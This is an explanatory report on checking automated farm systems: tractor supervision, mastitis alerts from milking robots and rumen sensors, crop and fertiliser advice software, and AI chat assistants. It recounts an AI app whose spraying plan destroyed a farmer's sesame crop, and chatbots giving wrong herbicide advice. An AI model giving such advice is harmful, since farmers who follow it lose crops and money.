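These waits are another reason why stopping for an obstacle can't depend on the supervisor. At 10 km/h, a tractor travels 1 kilometre in 6 minutes and 2.7 kilometres in 16 minutes.

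Reducing the number of calls helps more than having the supervisor work faster. If each machine called once an hour instead of three times, the mean wait with four working machines would fall from 16 minutes to about a minute and a half. At that rate, one person could answer calls from five tractors, the size of U.S. Sugar's fleet, with a mean wait of two minutes. Manufacturers can reduce calls by preventing false stops, as long as the tractors don't miss more real people as a result.

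The supervisor should also leave field visits to someone else. Suppose she is supervising three working machines and one call in 20 takes her away from the screen for 40 minutes, while the others still take four minutes on average. Calls would then fill 87% of her time, and the average wait would rise from six minutes to about an hour.

A supervisor who keeps up with her calls may still have little time for anything else. With four machines, she has 12 minutes an hour left, or three per machine, to look for problems that triggered no alert. A cultivator working too shallow could spoil much of a field before she noticed. A farm that wants her to find such faults should stop adding machines well before she can no longer keep up with the calls.

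### Accidents, false stops and response times

All the call rates above are invented, because good field data are hard to find. U.S. Sugar and John Deere describe how their systems are meant to work, but not how many false stops occur per hour or how long supervisors take to respond. The Manitoba researchers measured response times, but only in simulations where participants were waiting for something to happen. None of these sources gives an accident rate for driverless field machines. That doesn't mean there have been no accidents, and a buyer should ask the manufacturer.

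A manufacturer's injury-free record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If five tractors ran for every hour of a year, they would accumulate 43,800 hours. When an event hasn't happened in N hours, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 in N, so a year without an injury would rule out only rates above about one in 14,600 hours. A driver who works 2,000 hours a year takes about seven years to work that long, and a tractor that injured someone that often would be dangerous. Hours spent in empty fields at night are also poor evidence of safety around people, because the tractor has hardly been near anyone.

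Farms can collect useful evidence much sooner by logging every stop. The log should record the time, the cause, how long the supervisor took to respond, and whether she restarted the machine or sent someone. After a few weeks, the farm can use these figures in the queue calculation. The log will also show whether she is restarting machines within a second or two of seeing the picture, which would suggest that she has stopped examining it.

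The log omits obstacles that the machine never detected, just as a list of sick-cow alerts omits sick cows that the system missed. To find these failures, the farmer has to look for flattened posts and damaged implements, ask workers about near misses, and test whether the tractor stops for a dummy in its path.

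## Working through automated health alerts for livestock

Unlike the supervisor of a distant tractor, a farmer who gets a health alert can walk over and examine the animal. Mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, is a good test of whether farmers do so. It is one of the most common and costly diseases of dairy cows, and a farmer can often confirm it in a minute or two by looking at the milk.

In clinical mastitis, the milk changes visibly and may contain flakes, clots or pus. A mild case has no other signs. A moderate case also makes the udder swollen or sore, and a severe one gives the cow a fever or reduces her appetite, and can kill her. In subclinical mastitis, the milk looks normal but contains more white blood cells than usual. Visibly abnormal milk is unfit for sale, and EU food hygiene law requires producers to check for it at every milking, by eye or by an equivalent method. In a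 parlour, the person milking squirts a little milk from each teat and looks at it. On a farm with milking robots, sensors must check the milk instead.

Human milkers also miss some cases of clinical mastitis. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*, cite an estimate that milkers find about 80% of them. A Dutch mastitis researcher writes in the blog post *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013) that many milkers who see a few clots squirt out milk until it runs clear and then deliver the rest.

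### How a cow gets onto the list

Most milking robots measure how well the milk conducts electricity. Inflammation makes the udder's blood vessels leakier, which changes the salts in the milk. The robot measures each quarter of the udder separately, so it can compare a suspect quarter with the other three. Some robots also measure the milk's colour, temperature, yield or cell count. None of these readings is specific to mastitis. Conductivity, for example, also varies with the milk's fat content and temperature.

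The software lists a cow when her readings cross a threshold, and each manufacturer uses its own. GEA's list includes cows whose milk conductivity is at least 30% higher in the highest quarter than in the lowest over the last four milkings. Lemmer-Fullwood's robots compare each quarter with its own ten-day average. DeLaval's software combines conductivity, blood in the milk and the time since the last milking into an index from 1 to 6, and advises farmers to check any cow at 1.4 or above. Lely's adds yield, temperature and cell count. When Bausewein and colleagues asked these four companies how they defined clinical mastitis, none had a definition, and their alerts indicate only a possible udder problem.

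A rumen sensor is a capsule that the cow swallows. It stays in the reticulum, the compartment next to the rumen, and records her temperature, movement and chewing. Software then looks for departures from her normal temperature. The Austrian company smaXtec, which makes one such system, doesn't disclose how its software weighs the readings, so a farmer can't tell why it flagged a particular cow. A long drink of cold water can lower the temperature reading for three hours or more, and hot weather or being in heat can also change it.

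### Examining the cow

Bausewein and colleagues sent technicians to dairy farms in Bavaria to check cows thoroughly for mastitis. The technicians restrained each cow, looked at and felt her udder for redness, swelling and hardness, and drew the first milk from every quarter onto a plate. They then did a California Mastitis Test, in which a reagent thickens the milk if it contains many cells. This test can reveal subclinical mastitis, which has no visible signs.

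A farmer should also take the cow's temperature and see whether she is eating, because a severe case needs treatment at once. Abnormal milk has to stay out of the tank. A laboratory can identify the bacteria in a milk sample, which helps the farmer decide whether antibiotics are worth using, but growing the bacteria takes a day or two. DairyNZ's *Automated Mastitis Detection* advises New Zealand farmers that detection systems can greatly reduce the number of cows to inspect, but a person still has to confirm the problem and act on it.

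### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 milkings involve a cow with clinical mastitis, and that the robot has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 8 of the 10 true cases and 1% of the other 9,990 milkings, which is about 100. PPV is therefore

8 / (8 + 100) = 7%

The 140-cow herd described earlier would take about four weeks to reach 10,000 milkings. Its farmer would get around four alerts a day, but a true one only every three or four days. For half of the alerts to be true, the robot would need a specificity of 99.92%.

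Alerts on a Dutch research farm had an even lower PPV. In *Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems*, Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues analysed 508,744 milkings there between 2007 and 2009. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity 97.8%, but only 159 of the 11,156 alerts were true, a PPV of 1.4%. The staff received 15 alerts a day and checked only about 40% of them, so some alerts counted as false may have been true.

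The Bavarian figures come from one visit to each of 114 farms in 2019 and 2020, when technicians examined every cow that the robots milked. About 3.4% of the cows had clinical mastitis. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's case counts.

| Robot maker | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61% | 89% | 19% |
| GEA | 76% | 79% | 11% |
| Lely | 78% | 86% | 18% |
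| Lemmer-Fullwood | 68% | 92% | 17% |

These PPVs are higher than 7% even though specificity is well below 99%, because the Bavarian study counted cows and the example counted milkings. A cow with mastitis may have abnormal milk for days, so the share of cows with the disease on any given day is much larger than the share of milkings in which a new case appears. A buyer comparing two systems needs to know whether each seller counted cows or milkings.

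The international standard for milking robots sets targets of at least 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity. None of the four makers' robots came near the specificity target. Bausewein and colleagues judge sensitivity sufficient because the confidence intervals for all four makers include 70%. That is generous to DeLaval and Lemmer-Fullwood, whose measured values were below 70%, because an interval that includes the target shows only that the robots might have met it.

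Many of the false alerts have a cause. Cows with low cell counts in their last two monthly milk tests had two to five times the odds of correctly staying off the alert list, compared with cows whose counts were high both times. The robots were probably reacting to subclinical mastitis in many of the cows with high counts, but a farmer who checks such a cow and finds normal milk will still see the alert as false.

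### How many alerts farmers follow up

*Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* describes the best direct evidence, a student project by Klaske Buma on seven Dutch farms with Lely robots. Over three weeks, the researchers visited each farm five times, asked what the farmer had done about that day's alerts, and then examined the milk of every cow on the list. There were 421 alerts, each for one quarter of an udder. The farmers had checked 15 of them, or under 4%, and ten of those were clinical mastitis. The researchers found 39 clinical cases, so the farmers had missed 29, or 74%.

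The farmers were good at choosing which alerts to check, but they checked too few. If they had picked 15 alerts at random, they would probably have found one or two cases instead of ten. They looked for a sharp change in yield, a failed milking, or high conductivity together with flakes on the milk filter. They skipped cows when the filter was clean, yield was steady, the cow was often on the list, or they had no time. Checking every alert would have meant about 12 checks per farm per day.

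The study is small and more than ten years old, and all seven farms were around one village. The farmers were motivated enough to take part, so others may have checked even less. But the farmers in the study might have found some of the 29 cases a day or two later, and nobody knows how many would have healed without treatment. The researchers didn't examine cows that weren't on the list, so the 74% leaves out any cases the robots missed.

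For a later survey, *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection* (2023), Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues received complete answers from 47 of the Bavarian farmers whose herds they had examined. While 68% said they checked the alert lists twice a day, 42% said they went to look at a newly flagged cow only after four or more warnings in a row. On those farms, a cow that visits the robot 2.5 to three times a day and gets a warning each time waits at least a day before the farmer looks at her. The German government also recommended in 2012 that farmers examine every flagged cow immediately, but this seems to have had limited effect.

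The farmers reported spending a median of ten minutes a day checking udders in the barn. Their herds had a median of 65 cows, and the robots in the earlier study flagged about 15% of cows, which would be about ten in a herd of that size. That leaves about a minute per cow, including the time to find her, which is long enough to glance at the udder but not to do the examination described above.

Farmers who wait for repeated alerts probably also check the wrong cows. In the Dutch project, 13% of new alerts were clinical mastitis, compared with 5% of repeated ones. Repeated alerts more often came from cows with subclinical mastitis, which can stay on the alert list for weeks. So it makes some sense to stop checking cows that keep triggering alerts without visible signs, as 57% of the Bavarian farmers reported doing. But a farmer who ignored all repeated alerts would have missed nine of the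 39 clinical cases in the Dutch project.

Almost half of the Bavarian farmers thought there were too many false alerts, and the experiments on false alarms described earlier suggest they would check less as a result. Even so, 68% were satisfied with how well their robots detected mastitis. Their satisfaction may be weak evidence that the robots detect it well, because farmers rarely learn about the cases a robot missed. The survey also cites *Antimicrobial use and farmers' attitude toward mastitis treatment on dairy farms* as evidence that farms with robots detect mostly severe cases, as one would expect if farmers wait before checking.

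### Treating cows that never develop mastitis

Farmers can also act on alerts too readily. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed 102 mastitis alerts from smaXtec rumen sensors on nine German dairy farms in 2025. After each alert, farm staff examined the cow and took milk samples, and the researchers contacted the farm again four days later. Clinical mastitis was present in 21 cows at the first examination and appeared in another 19 within the four days. The positive predictive value was therefore 39.2% (confidence interval 30.3% to 48.9%), about half the 80% the researchers had expected.

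The Bavarian technicians saw each cow only once, so the robots' 11% to 19% is comparable to the rumen sensors' 21%, the share of cows that were ill at the first examination, rather than to this far higher figure. PPV also ranged from 0% to 100% between farms, though no farm had more than 23 alerts.

The farms treated most of the flagged cows, including most of those that never developed clinical mastitis.

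| Treatment | Clinical mastitis (40 cows) | No clinical mastitis (62 cows) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory drug only | 6 (15%) | 32 (51.6%) |
| Antibiotics, with or without an anti-inflammatory | 34 (85%) | 7 (11.3%) |
| No drugs | 0 | 23 (37.1%) |

Treating a healthy cow because of the alert alone would be a commission error, but it isn't clear that this happened. All nine farms said they confirmed alerts by at least one other method, most often the California Mastitis Test, and staff had examined every cow in the study. If staff relied too much on the system, they showed the strong form of automation bias, because they had already seen that the milk was normal.

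But normal milk wasn't very strong evidence against mastitis. According to smaXtec, a cow's temperature can change up to four days before she shows signs of the disease. Of the 81 cows with no clinical signs at the first examination, 19 (nearly one in four) developed them within four days. At those odds, giving a feverish cow an anti-inflammatory drug is a defensible precaution, since it may relieve her discomfort and doesn't encourage resistant bacteria.

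Antibiotics are harder to defend. German guidelines restrict their use against subclinical mastitis during lactation to special cases, and a farm would need a laboratory result to identify such a case. Antibiotics also make little difference to whether a cow clears an infection with *E. coli*, which was the most common cause of clinical mastitis in the study. Unnecessary use also harms other people by contributing to antibiotic resistance. Treating the seven cows that received antibiotics without developing mastitis therefore looks more like over-reliance than treating the 32 that received only anti-inflammatory drugs.

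Early treatment may also have worked. If it prevented mastitis in all 39 of the treated cows that stayed free of it, the alerts were right about 79 of the 102 cows, or 77%. If only the antibiotics prevented any cases, the figure is 46%. Pries and colleagues doubt that treatment prevented many cases, because they would have expected few severe ones if it had, and a fifth were severe. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because there were only eight severe cases and a system that responds to fever will pick out severe cases anyway. A better test would be to take flagged cows with normal milk, treat a random half immediately, and re-examine the rest every day.

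Other reasons for caution are that the company supplied the contact details for eight of the nine farms and that farmers reported the alerts themselves, so some alerts may be missing. Even so, the researchers' advice that an alert should never be the only reason for treatment is sound. A farm can follow it by agreeing a written rule with its vet, for example that staff give antibiotics only if the milk is abnormal, the cow is seriously ill or a laboratory has found bacteria that justify them. Staff should write down what they found before they give any drug, so that others can later tell whether they had a reason for treatment besides the alert.

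### Making the list manageable

Lely and Lemmer-Fullwood let farmers raise the alert threshold themselves, but doing so brings the trade-off described earlier. When Bausewein and colleagues applied a higher threshold to DeLaval's index, specificity rose markedly but sensitivity fell drastically.

According to the Bavarian survey, *Mastitis alert preferences of farmers milking with automatic milking systems* (2012) concluded that alerts should be prompt, rarely false and graded by severity. Unlike a higher threshold, grading lets the farmer start with the most likely cases without losing the others.

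Steeneveld and colleagues tested how well software could sort true alerts from false ones. They cited a large Dutch survey in which 65% of farmers with robots used no explicit rule to choose which cows to check. Their method starts with the share of all alerts that are true, then adjusts the odds for each detail of the alert according to how much more common that detail is among true alerts than among false ones.

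Their counts show how this works. The odds that an alert was true were 159 to 10,997, or about 1 to 69. A fall in yield of more than 40% occurred in 29% of true alerts and 5.5% of false ones, so it multiplies the odds by 5.2. Conductivity and colour sensors both triggered 38% of true alerts and 7.6% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 5.1. An alert with both features has a probability of

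(5.2 × 5.1) / (5.2 × 5.1 + 69) = 28%

For an alert from conductivity alone, with yield down by less than 10%, the same method gives about 0.25%. A farmer with time to examine only three cows should start with the first kind. The calculation assumes that the details are independent within each group of alerts. If they overlap, the 28% is too high.

The researchers built their models using data from two-thirds of the cows and tested them on the rest. They compared details of the alert with the cow's history (her age, stage of lactation, cell counts and past mastitis). The table shows how many false alerts each model could remove, depending on how many true alerts the farm wanted to keep.

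| Information used | Keeping 95% of true alerts | Keeping 90% | Keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's history | 4% | 19% | 40% |
| Details of the alert | 25% | 33% | 54% |
| Both | 31% | 35% | 57% |

A cow's history did little to help separate true alerts from false ones, because cows with either kind had similar histories. A high cell count makes a cow more likely to get onto the alert list, but it is little help in telling which cows on the list have clinical mastitis today. Simple rules also did badly. Checking only alerts with very high conductivity would have missed 55% of the true ones, and checking only cows with no other alert in the previous few days would have missed half.

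If the farm had used both kinds of information and kept 90% of true alerts, it would have avoided 1,273 fruitless checks but missed five more cases. At the $5 a check assumed earlier, that saves about $1,270 for each additional case missed, which is probably worthwhile for mild cases but not for a severe one. The remaining list would still have contained about 50 false alerts for every true one, compared with 70 before. Ranking helps, but not enough to make the alerts trustworthy. The study used stored data from a single farm, so it can't show whether farmers with a ranked list would check more cows.

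A quick confirming test does more to improve the evidence about each cow. In the Bavarian study, the robots flagged 170 cows with clinical mastitis and about 907 without it. Suppose the farmer checks some milk drawn from each one, recognises 80% of the true cases and wrongly suspects 1% of the others. The farmer would identify 136 true cases and nine false ones, a PPV of 94%. But because the robots missed some cases, those 136 would be only 57% of the 239 cows with clinical mastitis. The test would miss some cases too, so a cow that passes it should be checked again if she is flagged again, not put on a list of cows to ignore.

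On a busy day, the farmer could first check flagged cows that are off their feed or whose milk yield has dropped sharply, then those flagged by more than one sensor, then other new alerts, and finally repeated alerts. If she runs out of time, the cows she didn't reach should go first on the next round, so that the same cows don't miss their check every day.

### Cows that aren't on the list

The Bavarian robots missed 69 of the 239 cows with clinical mastitis. At the same rates, the list for the 140-cow herd would have about 21 cows, three of them with clinical mastitis, and the other 119 would include one or two missed cases. Drawing milk from all 119 every day would take too long, so the farmer needs quicker ways to find the missed cases.

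Whoever checks the alerts should look first at cows that are overdue for milking. A cow with severe mastitis may be too ill to walk to the milking robot, and the robot can't measure milk it hasn't collected. On a Dutch research farm, 68 of 227 recorded cases had no alert that counted as a match, although 40 of those 68 had an alert the day before. Staff found such cases partly through long gaps between milkings and partly through clots on the milk filter.

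The filter strains milk from many cows, so flakes on it show that at least one has mastitis but not which one. A clean filter is less informative, because mastitis can also make milk watery, which leaves nothing on the filter. Three-quarters of the Bavarian farmers considered the filter very important in deciding whether to examine a flagged cow, and the Dutch farmers gave a clean filter as a reason not to. The filter is better used to prompt a closer search when it has flakes than to justify skipping flagged cows when it is clean.

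Monthly milk testing, where a farm has it, is a further check on every cow. A laboratory measures the cell counts, so the results don't depend on the robot's sensors. The farmer can compare them with the month's alerts and examine any cow that had a high count but no alert. If there are many such cows, she should have the sensors serviced or lower the alert threshold.

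## Checking automated advice on crops

Crop advice is harder to check than a mastitis alert because the results take weeks or months to appear, and by then the weather has affected them too. If wheat yields well after software recommended 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, the farmer still doesn't know whether 150 would have been enough.

### What the software leaves out

Most crop advice software calculates a recommendation from measurements, forecasts and past trials. A chat assistant built on a language model instead answers questions in ordinary language, using patterns learned from large amounts of text and sometimes documents it looks up.

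| Advice | What it uses | What it often leaves out | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | Weather, soil moisture, crop stage | Pump breakdowns, differences within the field | One probe sits in a wet hollow, so the field stays dry |
| Fertiliser | Soil tests, previous crop, expected yield | Recent manure, ground too wet to drive on | Someone enters a soil value in the wrong units |
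| Spraying | Disease forecasts, variety, growth stage | How much disease is in this field | The weather station is in the next valley |
| Planting | Soil temperature, forecast, variety trials | Available seed, labour and machinery | The trials were on a different soil |
| Chat assistant | Its training text, any documents it retrieves, the farmer's question | Whatever the farmer didn't mention, recent changes in product approval | It gives advice for another crop or country |

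Even official advice can miss large differences between fields. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six English wheat fields for which the national fertiliser guide recommended 190 to 210 kg/ha of nitrogen, while the most profitable rates ranged from 10 to 322 kg/ha.

Wang and colleagues built a model that predicts how yield responds to nitrogen and then chooses the rate N that maximises

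Y(N) − ρ × N / 1000

where Y is the yield in tonnes per hectare and ρ is the price of a kilogram of nitrogen in kilograms of grain. Near the best rate, this curve is almost flat. A small error in the predicted response can therefore move the recommendation by tens of kilograms, though the farmer usually loses little by it. In a test on 53 past seasons, the median loss was 0.13 tonnes of grain per hectare, but in 2002 and 2022 it was two to three tonnes. A correction to the model didn't fix the worst seasons. A good average record is therefore little protection in an unusual year.

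A recommendation can also be right for the crop but impractical on the farm. In 2025–26 the researchers used their system on two commercial farms and in two field trials, and logged 17 practical constraints that the original recommendations had not allowed for, none of which concerned the predicted response to nitrogen. For example, saturated soil kept machines out of the fields in February, and one grower had replaced bagged fertiliser with manure and slurry.

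### Mistakes in advice from chat assistants

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in the Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app how to control weeds and pests in his sesame. According to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026), he followed its plan exactly, including spraying herbicide by drone. The next day his seedlings began to die. He lost his entire 10-hectare crop, worth an estimated 150,000 yuan (a little over $20,000).

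Technicians blamed fomesafen, a herbicide unsuitable for sesame fields, but Strip-Till Farmer names a different herbicide, flufenacet. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product he used. According to Strip-Till Farmer, the app warned that its answers might be incorrect and asked users to verify them, but it apparently didn't explain how.

Researchers have tested chat assistants in several ways, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often they give farmers harmful advice. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, testers rated four chatbots' answers about weeds from poor to excellent. The testers were four weed scientists who asked 24 realistic questions, according to Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation*. The foundation's own ExtensionBot came third with 54% of the available points, but it was the only one that consistently linked to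 its sources. DeepSeek wrongly said that the herbicide metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed. The two herbicides act on the same part of the plant, so resistance to one can extend to the other.

Answers can also leave out important details. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, compared AI answers to questions from Bihar, India, with facts that four experts had approved. The experts had five to ten years' experience and included extension officers, who advise farmers. GPT-4o Mini's answers contained 26% of the approved facts, and 50% after further training on agricultural facts. The paper's combined score for completeness and accuracy rose less. The two scores imply that the share of the model's statements that matched an approved fact fell from roughly 64% to 53%, though an unmatched statement may still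 be true. The researchers work for Digital Green, which develops agricultural AI assistants.

GPT-4o Mini is an old model, and newer ones probably know more about farming. *AgriEval* (2025) classified 200 of GPT-4o Mini's errors on agricultural questions and found that most came from missing knowledge. Better models and reference documents should reduce such errors. But even a newer model can't account for information the farmer forgets to mention, such as the use of manure.

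*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Ghana that checks its pest advice against a database of registered products, crop stages and dose limits before an extension officer reviews it. In 1,240 simulated cases, 94% of answers met all the safety rules, compared with 86% when the assistant used a different, open-source model. Another language model scored the answers, after the researchers had compared its judgements with experts'. When a similar case comes up, the assistant reuses answers that officers have approved, so one mistaken approval could affect many farmers.

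The errors in these studies call for different checks.

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A herbicide that kills the crop | The crops listed on the label |
| Dose | A rate for a stronger or weaker formulation | The maximum dose on the label |
| Locality | Advice for rice pests in Bihar, used in western Kenya | The national product register or a local adviser |
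| Purpose | Advice for feed wheat, given to a grower of milling wheat | The buyer's quality requirements |
| Diagnosis | A leaf disease misread from a photograph | Several plants, or a laboratory test |

The example of wrong purpose comes from the trial by Wang and colleagues, where a language model adjusted the timing and size of nitrogen doses. Millers typically want wheat with 13% protein, which late nitrogen helps provide. The model treated one milling farm as if it grew animal feed, and an agronomist caught the error the same day. *Hallucination Behavior in Multimodal LLMs Across Agricultural Image Interpretation and Generation Tasks* (2026) gives examples of the last kind, in which a model misread leaf diseases despite distinct spots.

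### Distrust at first, over-reliance later

Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers online in autumn 2024. Each farmer used a slider three times to show how much they would pay for an AI tool's or a human adviser's advice on spraying wheat with fungicide. The researchers gave past success rates for the tool and the adviser (85%, 90% or 95%) and described the two as otherwise the same. Success meant the advice had improved the farm's economic result.

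The farmers showed clear algorithm aversion. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, a later paper on the survey, reports that the AI had to perform 11–30% better than the human for most farmers to value the two equally. When both performed equally well, the AI had to cost 21–56% less for most farmers to prefer it.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The payments were hypothetical, and success rates ranged only from 85% to 95%, so no farmer saw an AI tool more than about 12% better than the adviser. Most of the 11–30% range is therefore an extrapolation, and a 30% improvement is impossible over an adviser who is right 90% of the time.

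The farmers' preference may also be partly sensible. A success rate doesn't show how bad the failures are, and a farmer may expect a human to notice advice that would kill the whole crop. Most of the farmers also reported good experiences with their advisers and rather bad ones with earlier software. But distrust of decision tools can lead farmers to spray more than they need to. Massfeller and colleagues cite evidence that these tools can halve fungicide use compared with spraying by the calendar, without increasing the risk of disease.

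Wu was sceptical too when he first heard about AI software in 2025, but he later began asking it for advice every day. Gardezi and colleagues report growing concern in the industry that farmers overrate the scientific validity of AI recommendations.

A farmer has to judge new software by its reputation but later judges it by her own experience, so both distrust and over-reliance can occur. That experience can be misleading. If the software recommends a fungicide that the wheat doesn't need, the wheat stays healthy and the advice appears to have worked. Too much nitrogen often produces a good crop too. A farmer can therefore come to trust software that regularly wastes her money.

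A run of good advice is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 2% of answers are badly wrong, the chance of getting 50 acceptable answers in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If most of those questions were routine, the answers are little help in judging whether the next herbicide recommendation is safe.

Research outside farming also suggests that aversion doesn't fully explain how people respond to automated advice. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments and finds that they challenge simple accounts of aversion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong.

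None of the farm studies here followed the same users over time, so the evidence that farmers go from distrust to over-reliance comes mostly from Wu's story. Researchers at UOC, a university in Catalonia, studied farmers' mistrust of digital irrigation and presented their work as a starting point for long-term studies. No one appears to have tested how many farmers or agronomists accept deliberately wrong crop advice. Massfeller (2025), in *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers’ risk assessment*, planned an experiment to find out what information makes farmers most willing to follow AI advice. The results would be useful, but greater willingness to follow advice helps only when the advice is right.

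### A routine for checking advice

1. Confirm the inputs. Check the field, crop, growth stage, soil values and units, and add anything relevant that the software didn't ask about, such as manure. In a question to a chat assistant, also give the location and what the crop is for.
2. Inspect the field. Look in several places, including some where the software found no problem. Before irrigating, dig down to the roots and feel the soil.
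3. Compare the advice with the product label and a local threshold. The label lists permitted crops, doses and timings. The threshold is the level of pests or disease at which treatment is worthwhile.
4. Leave a comparison strip, either untreated or managed in the farm's usual way.
5. Record the recommendation, what was actually done, the reason for any change, and the result.

The third step matters most for pesticides, because spraying can't be undone. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) says that a model should cite labels or official material and never recommend doses that the label doesn't allow. The farmer should still read the label herself, since a chat assistant may misquote it. Asking a second chat assistant is a weaker check because both may have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

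A threshold protects against unnecessary treatment. EU farmers have to follow integrated pest management. Massfeller and colleagues explain that this means farmers should use pesticides only after trying other measures and once the infestation reaches a certain level. If the software recommends spraying below that level, the farmer should find out which factors it used that she hasn't considered.

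Wu could have checked whether the label allowed the herbicide on sesame. He could also have sprayed a tenth of a hectare and waited a day, which would have cost him about 1,500 yuan of sesame instead of 150,000. But some herbicides take much longer to show damage, so a small test can't replace reading the label.

### Finding a wrong soil value

In a hypothetical example, software recommends nitrogen for a 50-hectare wheat field with the formula

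rate = (crop's need − soil's supply) / share of fertiliser the crop takes up

The crop needs 200 kg/ha, the soil supplies 80, and the crop takes up 60% of the fertiliser. The right rate is therefore (200 − 80) / 0.6, or 200 kg/ha.

The laboratory reports soil nitrogen as 20 milligrams per kilogram. The top 30 centimetres of soil weigh about 4,000 tonnes per hectare, so this equals 80 kg/ha. But the farmer types 20 into a box that expects kg/ha, and the software recommends (200 − 20) / 0.6, or 300 kg/ha. Following this advice would waste 5,000 kilograms of nitrogen across the field.

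| Step | What the farmer would find | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the inputs | The units on the laboratory report and the screen differ | Yes, before spreading |
| Inspect the field | Perhaps a dark green crop that doesn't look short of nitrogen | Possibly |
| Compare with a local guide | A typical rate of about 200 kg/ha | Yes, if she looks for the reason |
| Leave a strip at 200 kg/ha | About the same yield as at 300 | Yes, but only at harvest |
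| Record the outcome | No benefit from the extra nitrogen | In time for next year |

The local guide should prompt her to check the inputs again, but it can't show which rate is right, since the best rates in the six English fields differed so much from the guide's. Checking against the guide also wouldn't reveal a smaller error. If she typed 60 instead of 80, the software would recommend 233 kg/ha, which looks reasonable.

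Confirming the inputs won't help if the soil sample was misleading. Suppose it came from a patch where a manure heap once stood, and the laboratory correctly found 140 kg/ha there. The software would recommend only 100 kg/ha for the whole field. A strip given the usual 200 kg/ha would probably look greener than the rest within a few weeks, perhaps early enough for the farmer to give the rest of the field more.

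In a similar check on one farm in the study by Wang and colleagues, the grower asked for a new calculation for the farm's own soil, which cut the season's nitrogen by 18.2%.

### What a comparison strip can show

Yields vary within a field, so one strip may do better or worse than the rest by chance. Several strips are better, spread across typical parts of the field and each wide enough to harvest separately. For fungicide, the untreated strips should be narrow, and the farmer shouldn't leave any if the disease could spread badly or the law requires treatment.

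Even careful trials leave much uncertainty. At one site in 2024–25, Wang and colleagues compared their model's recommendation of 197 kg of nitrogen per hectare with an expert programme of 320 kg. The plots yielded 7.16 tonnes per hectare at the lower rate and 7.52 at the higher. With only four plots for each rate, the difference could be due to chance, but the lower rate could also have reduced the yield by a tonne per hectare. On the measured yields, the lower rate was the better choice. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, the extra 123 kg of nitrogen cost as much as 615 kg of grain and produced 360 kg.

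The farmer also needs to measure quality. In all five trials that season, yields didn't differ significantly, but the grain had less protein under the model's recommendation. At one site, protein fell from 12.1% to 10.2%. A grower of milling wheat who compared only yields could think she had saved money on fertiliser and then have the miller reject her grain.

The next season, after growers and agronomists had adjusted the recommendations, two trials used 24% and 12.5% less nitrogen than the expert programmes without a significant loss of yield or protein. It isn't clear how much the adjustments helped, because the trials were in different fields and the cuts in nitrogen were smaller than before.

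A strip also tests only one version of the software in one season. In 2023–24 an earlier version of the same model recommended 18% more nitrogen than the standard programme, with no gain in yield. It makes sense to leave new strips after a major update and repeat them in wet and dry years.

### AgriSense and checks before a robot acts

When software passes its recommendations directly to a machine, some checks have to be automatic. Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026), in *AgriSense*, describe a greenhouse robot with such checks. They tested it only in a virtual greenhouse, so it is unknown how accurate it would be in a real one or whether its treatments would help plants.

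In one research design, a model receives a camera image, a written instruction and sensor readings. It proposes 12 climate and soil settings, a zone for the robot to visit, and whether to intervene there. Other software checks these proposals before anything moves. Settings must be within safe limits for the crop and equipment. Before the robot sprays, the proposal must also be recent and have a high enough confidence score, and the plant must be within reach. Conventional controllers then carry out the accepted commands. In tests of a virtual arm, the system accepted 32 targets and rejected eight at the boundary.

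Such limits stop impossible or extreme actions, but many wrong actions are possible and moderate. The robot can reach a healthy plant as easily as a diseased one. Wang and colleagues similarly prevented their language model from exceeding the season's total nitrogen, but an agronomist had to notice that the model had confused milling wheat with feed wheat.

A person who approves the robot's proposals also needs to know which evidence affected those proposals. The AgriSense model chose the right zone in 43 of 44 test cases, and did just as well without the camera image. A grower who approved a proposal because the picture looked convincing might therefore be relying on an image that had not affected the proposal. The model also did much worse on real images. Until tests on real plants show otherwise, a grower could let such a system adjust the temperature within narrow limits but should look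 at the plant before approving a spray.

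## Checking automated inspection on processing lines

A grower can take an afternoon to check a spraying recommendation, but an inspector at the end of a chicken line running at 140 birds a minute has about 0.43 seconds to decide whether each carcass is fit to eat. Cameras can keep up with this speed, and plants use them to sort carcasses, fruit and packages, but people still have to find out what the cameras miss.

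### How the machines sort

An ordinary camera records red, green and blue light, from which software can measure colour, shape and size well enough to find torn skin on a chicken, a green patch on a potato or a missing label on a pack. A spectral system measures many narrow bands of light, often including near-infrared, which people can't see. Water, fat and blood absorb these bands differently, so the system can detect a bruise under an apple's skin or a diseased carcass that looks almost normal. The equipment tracks each item along the line, and a gate, arm or air jet removes those the software classes as defective.

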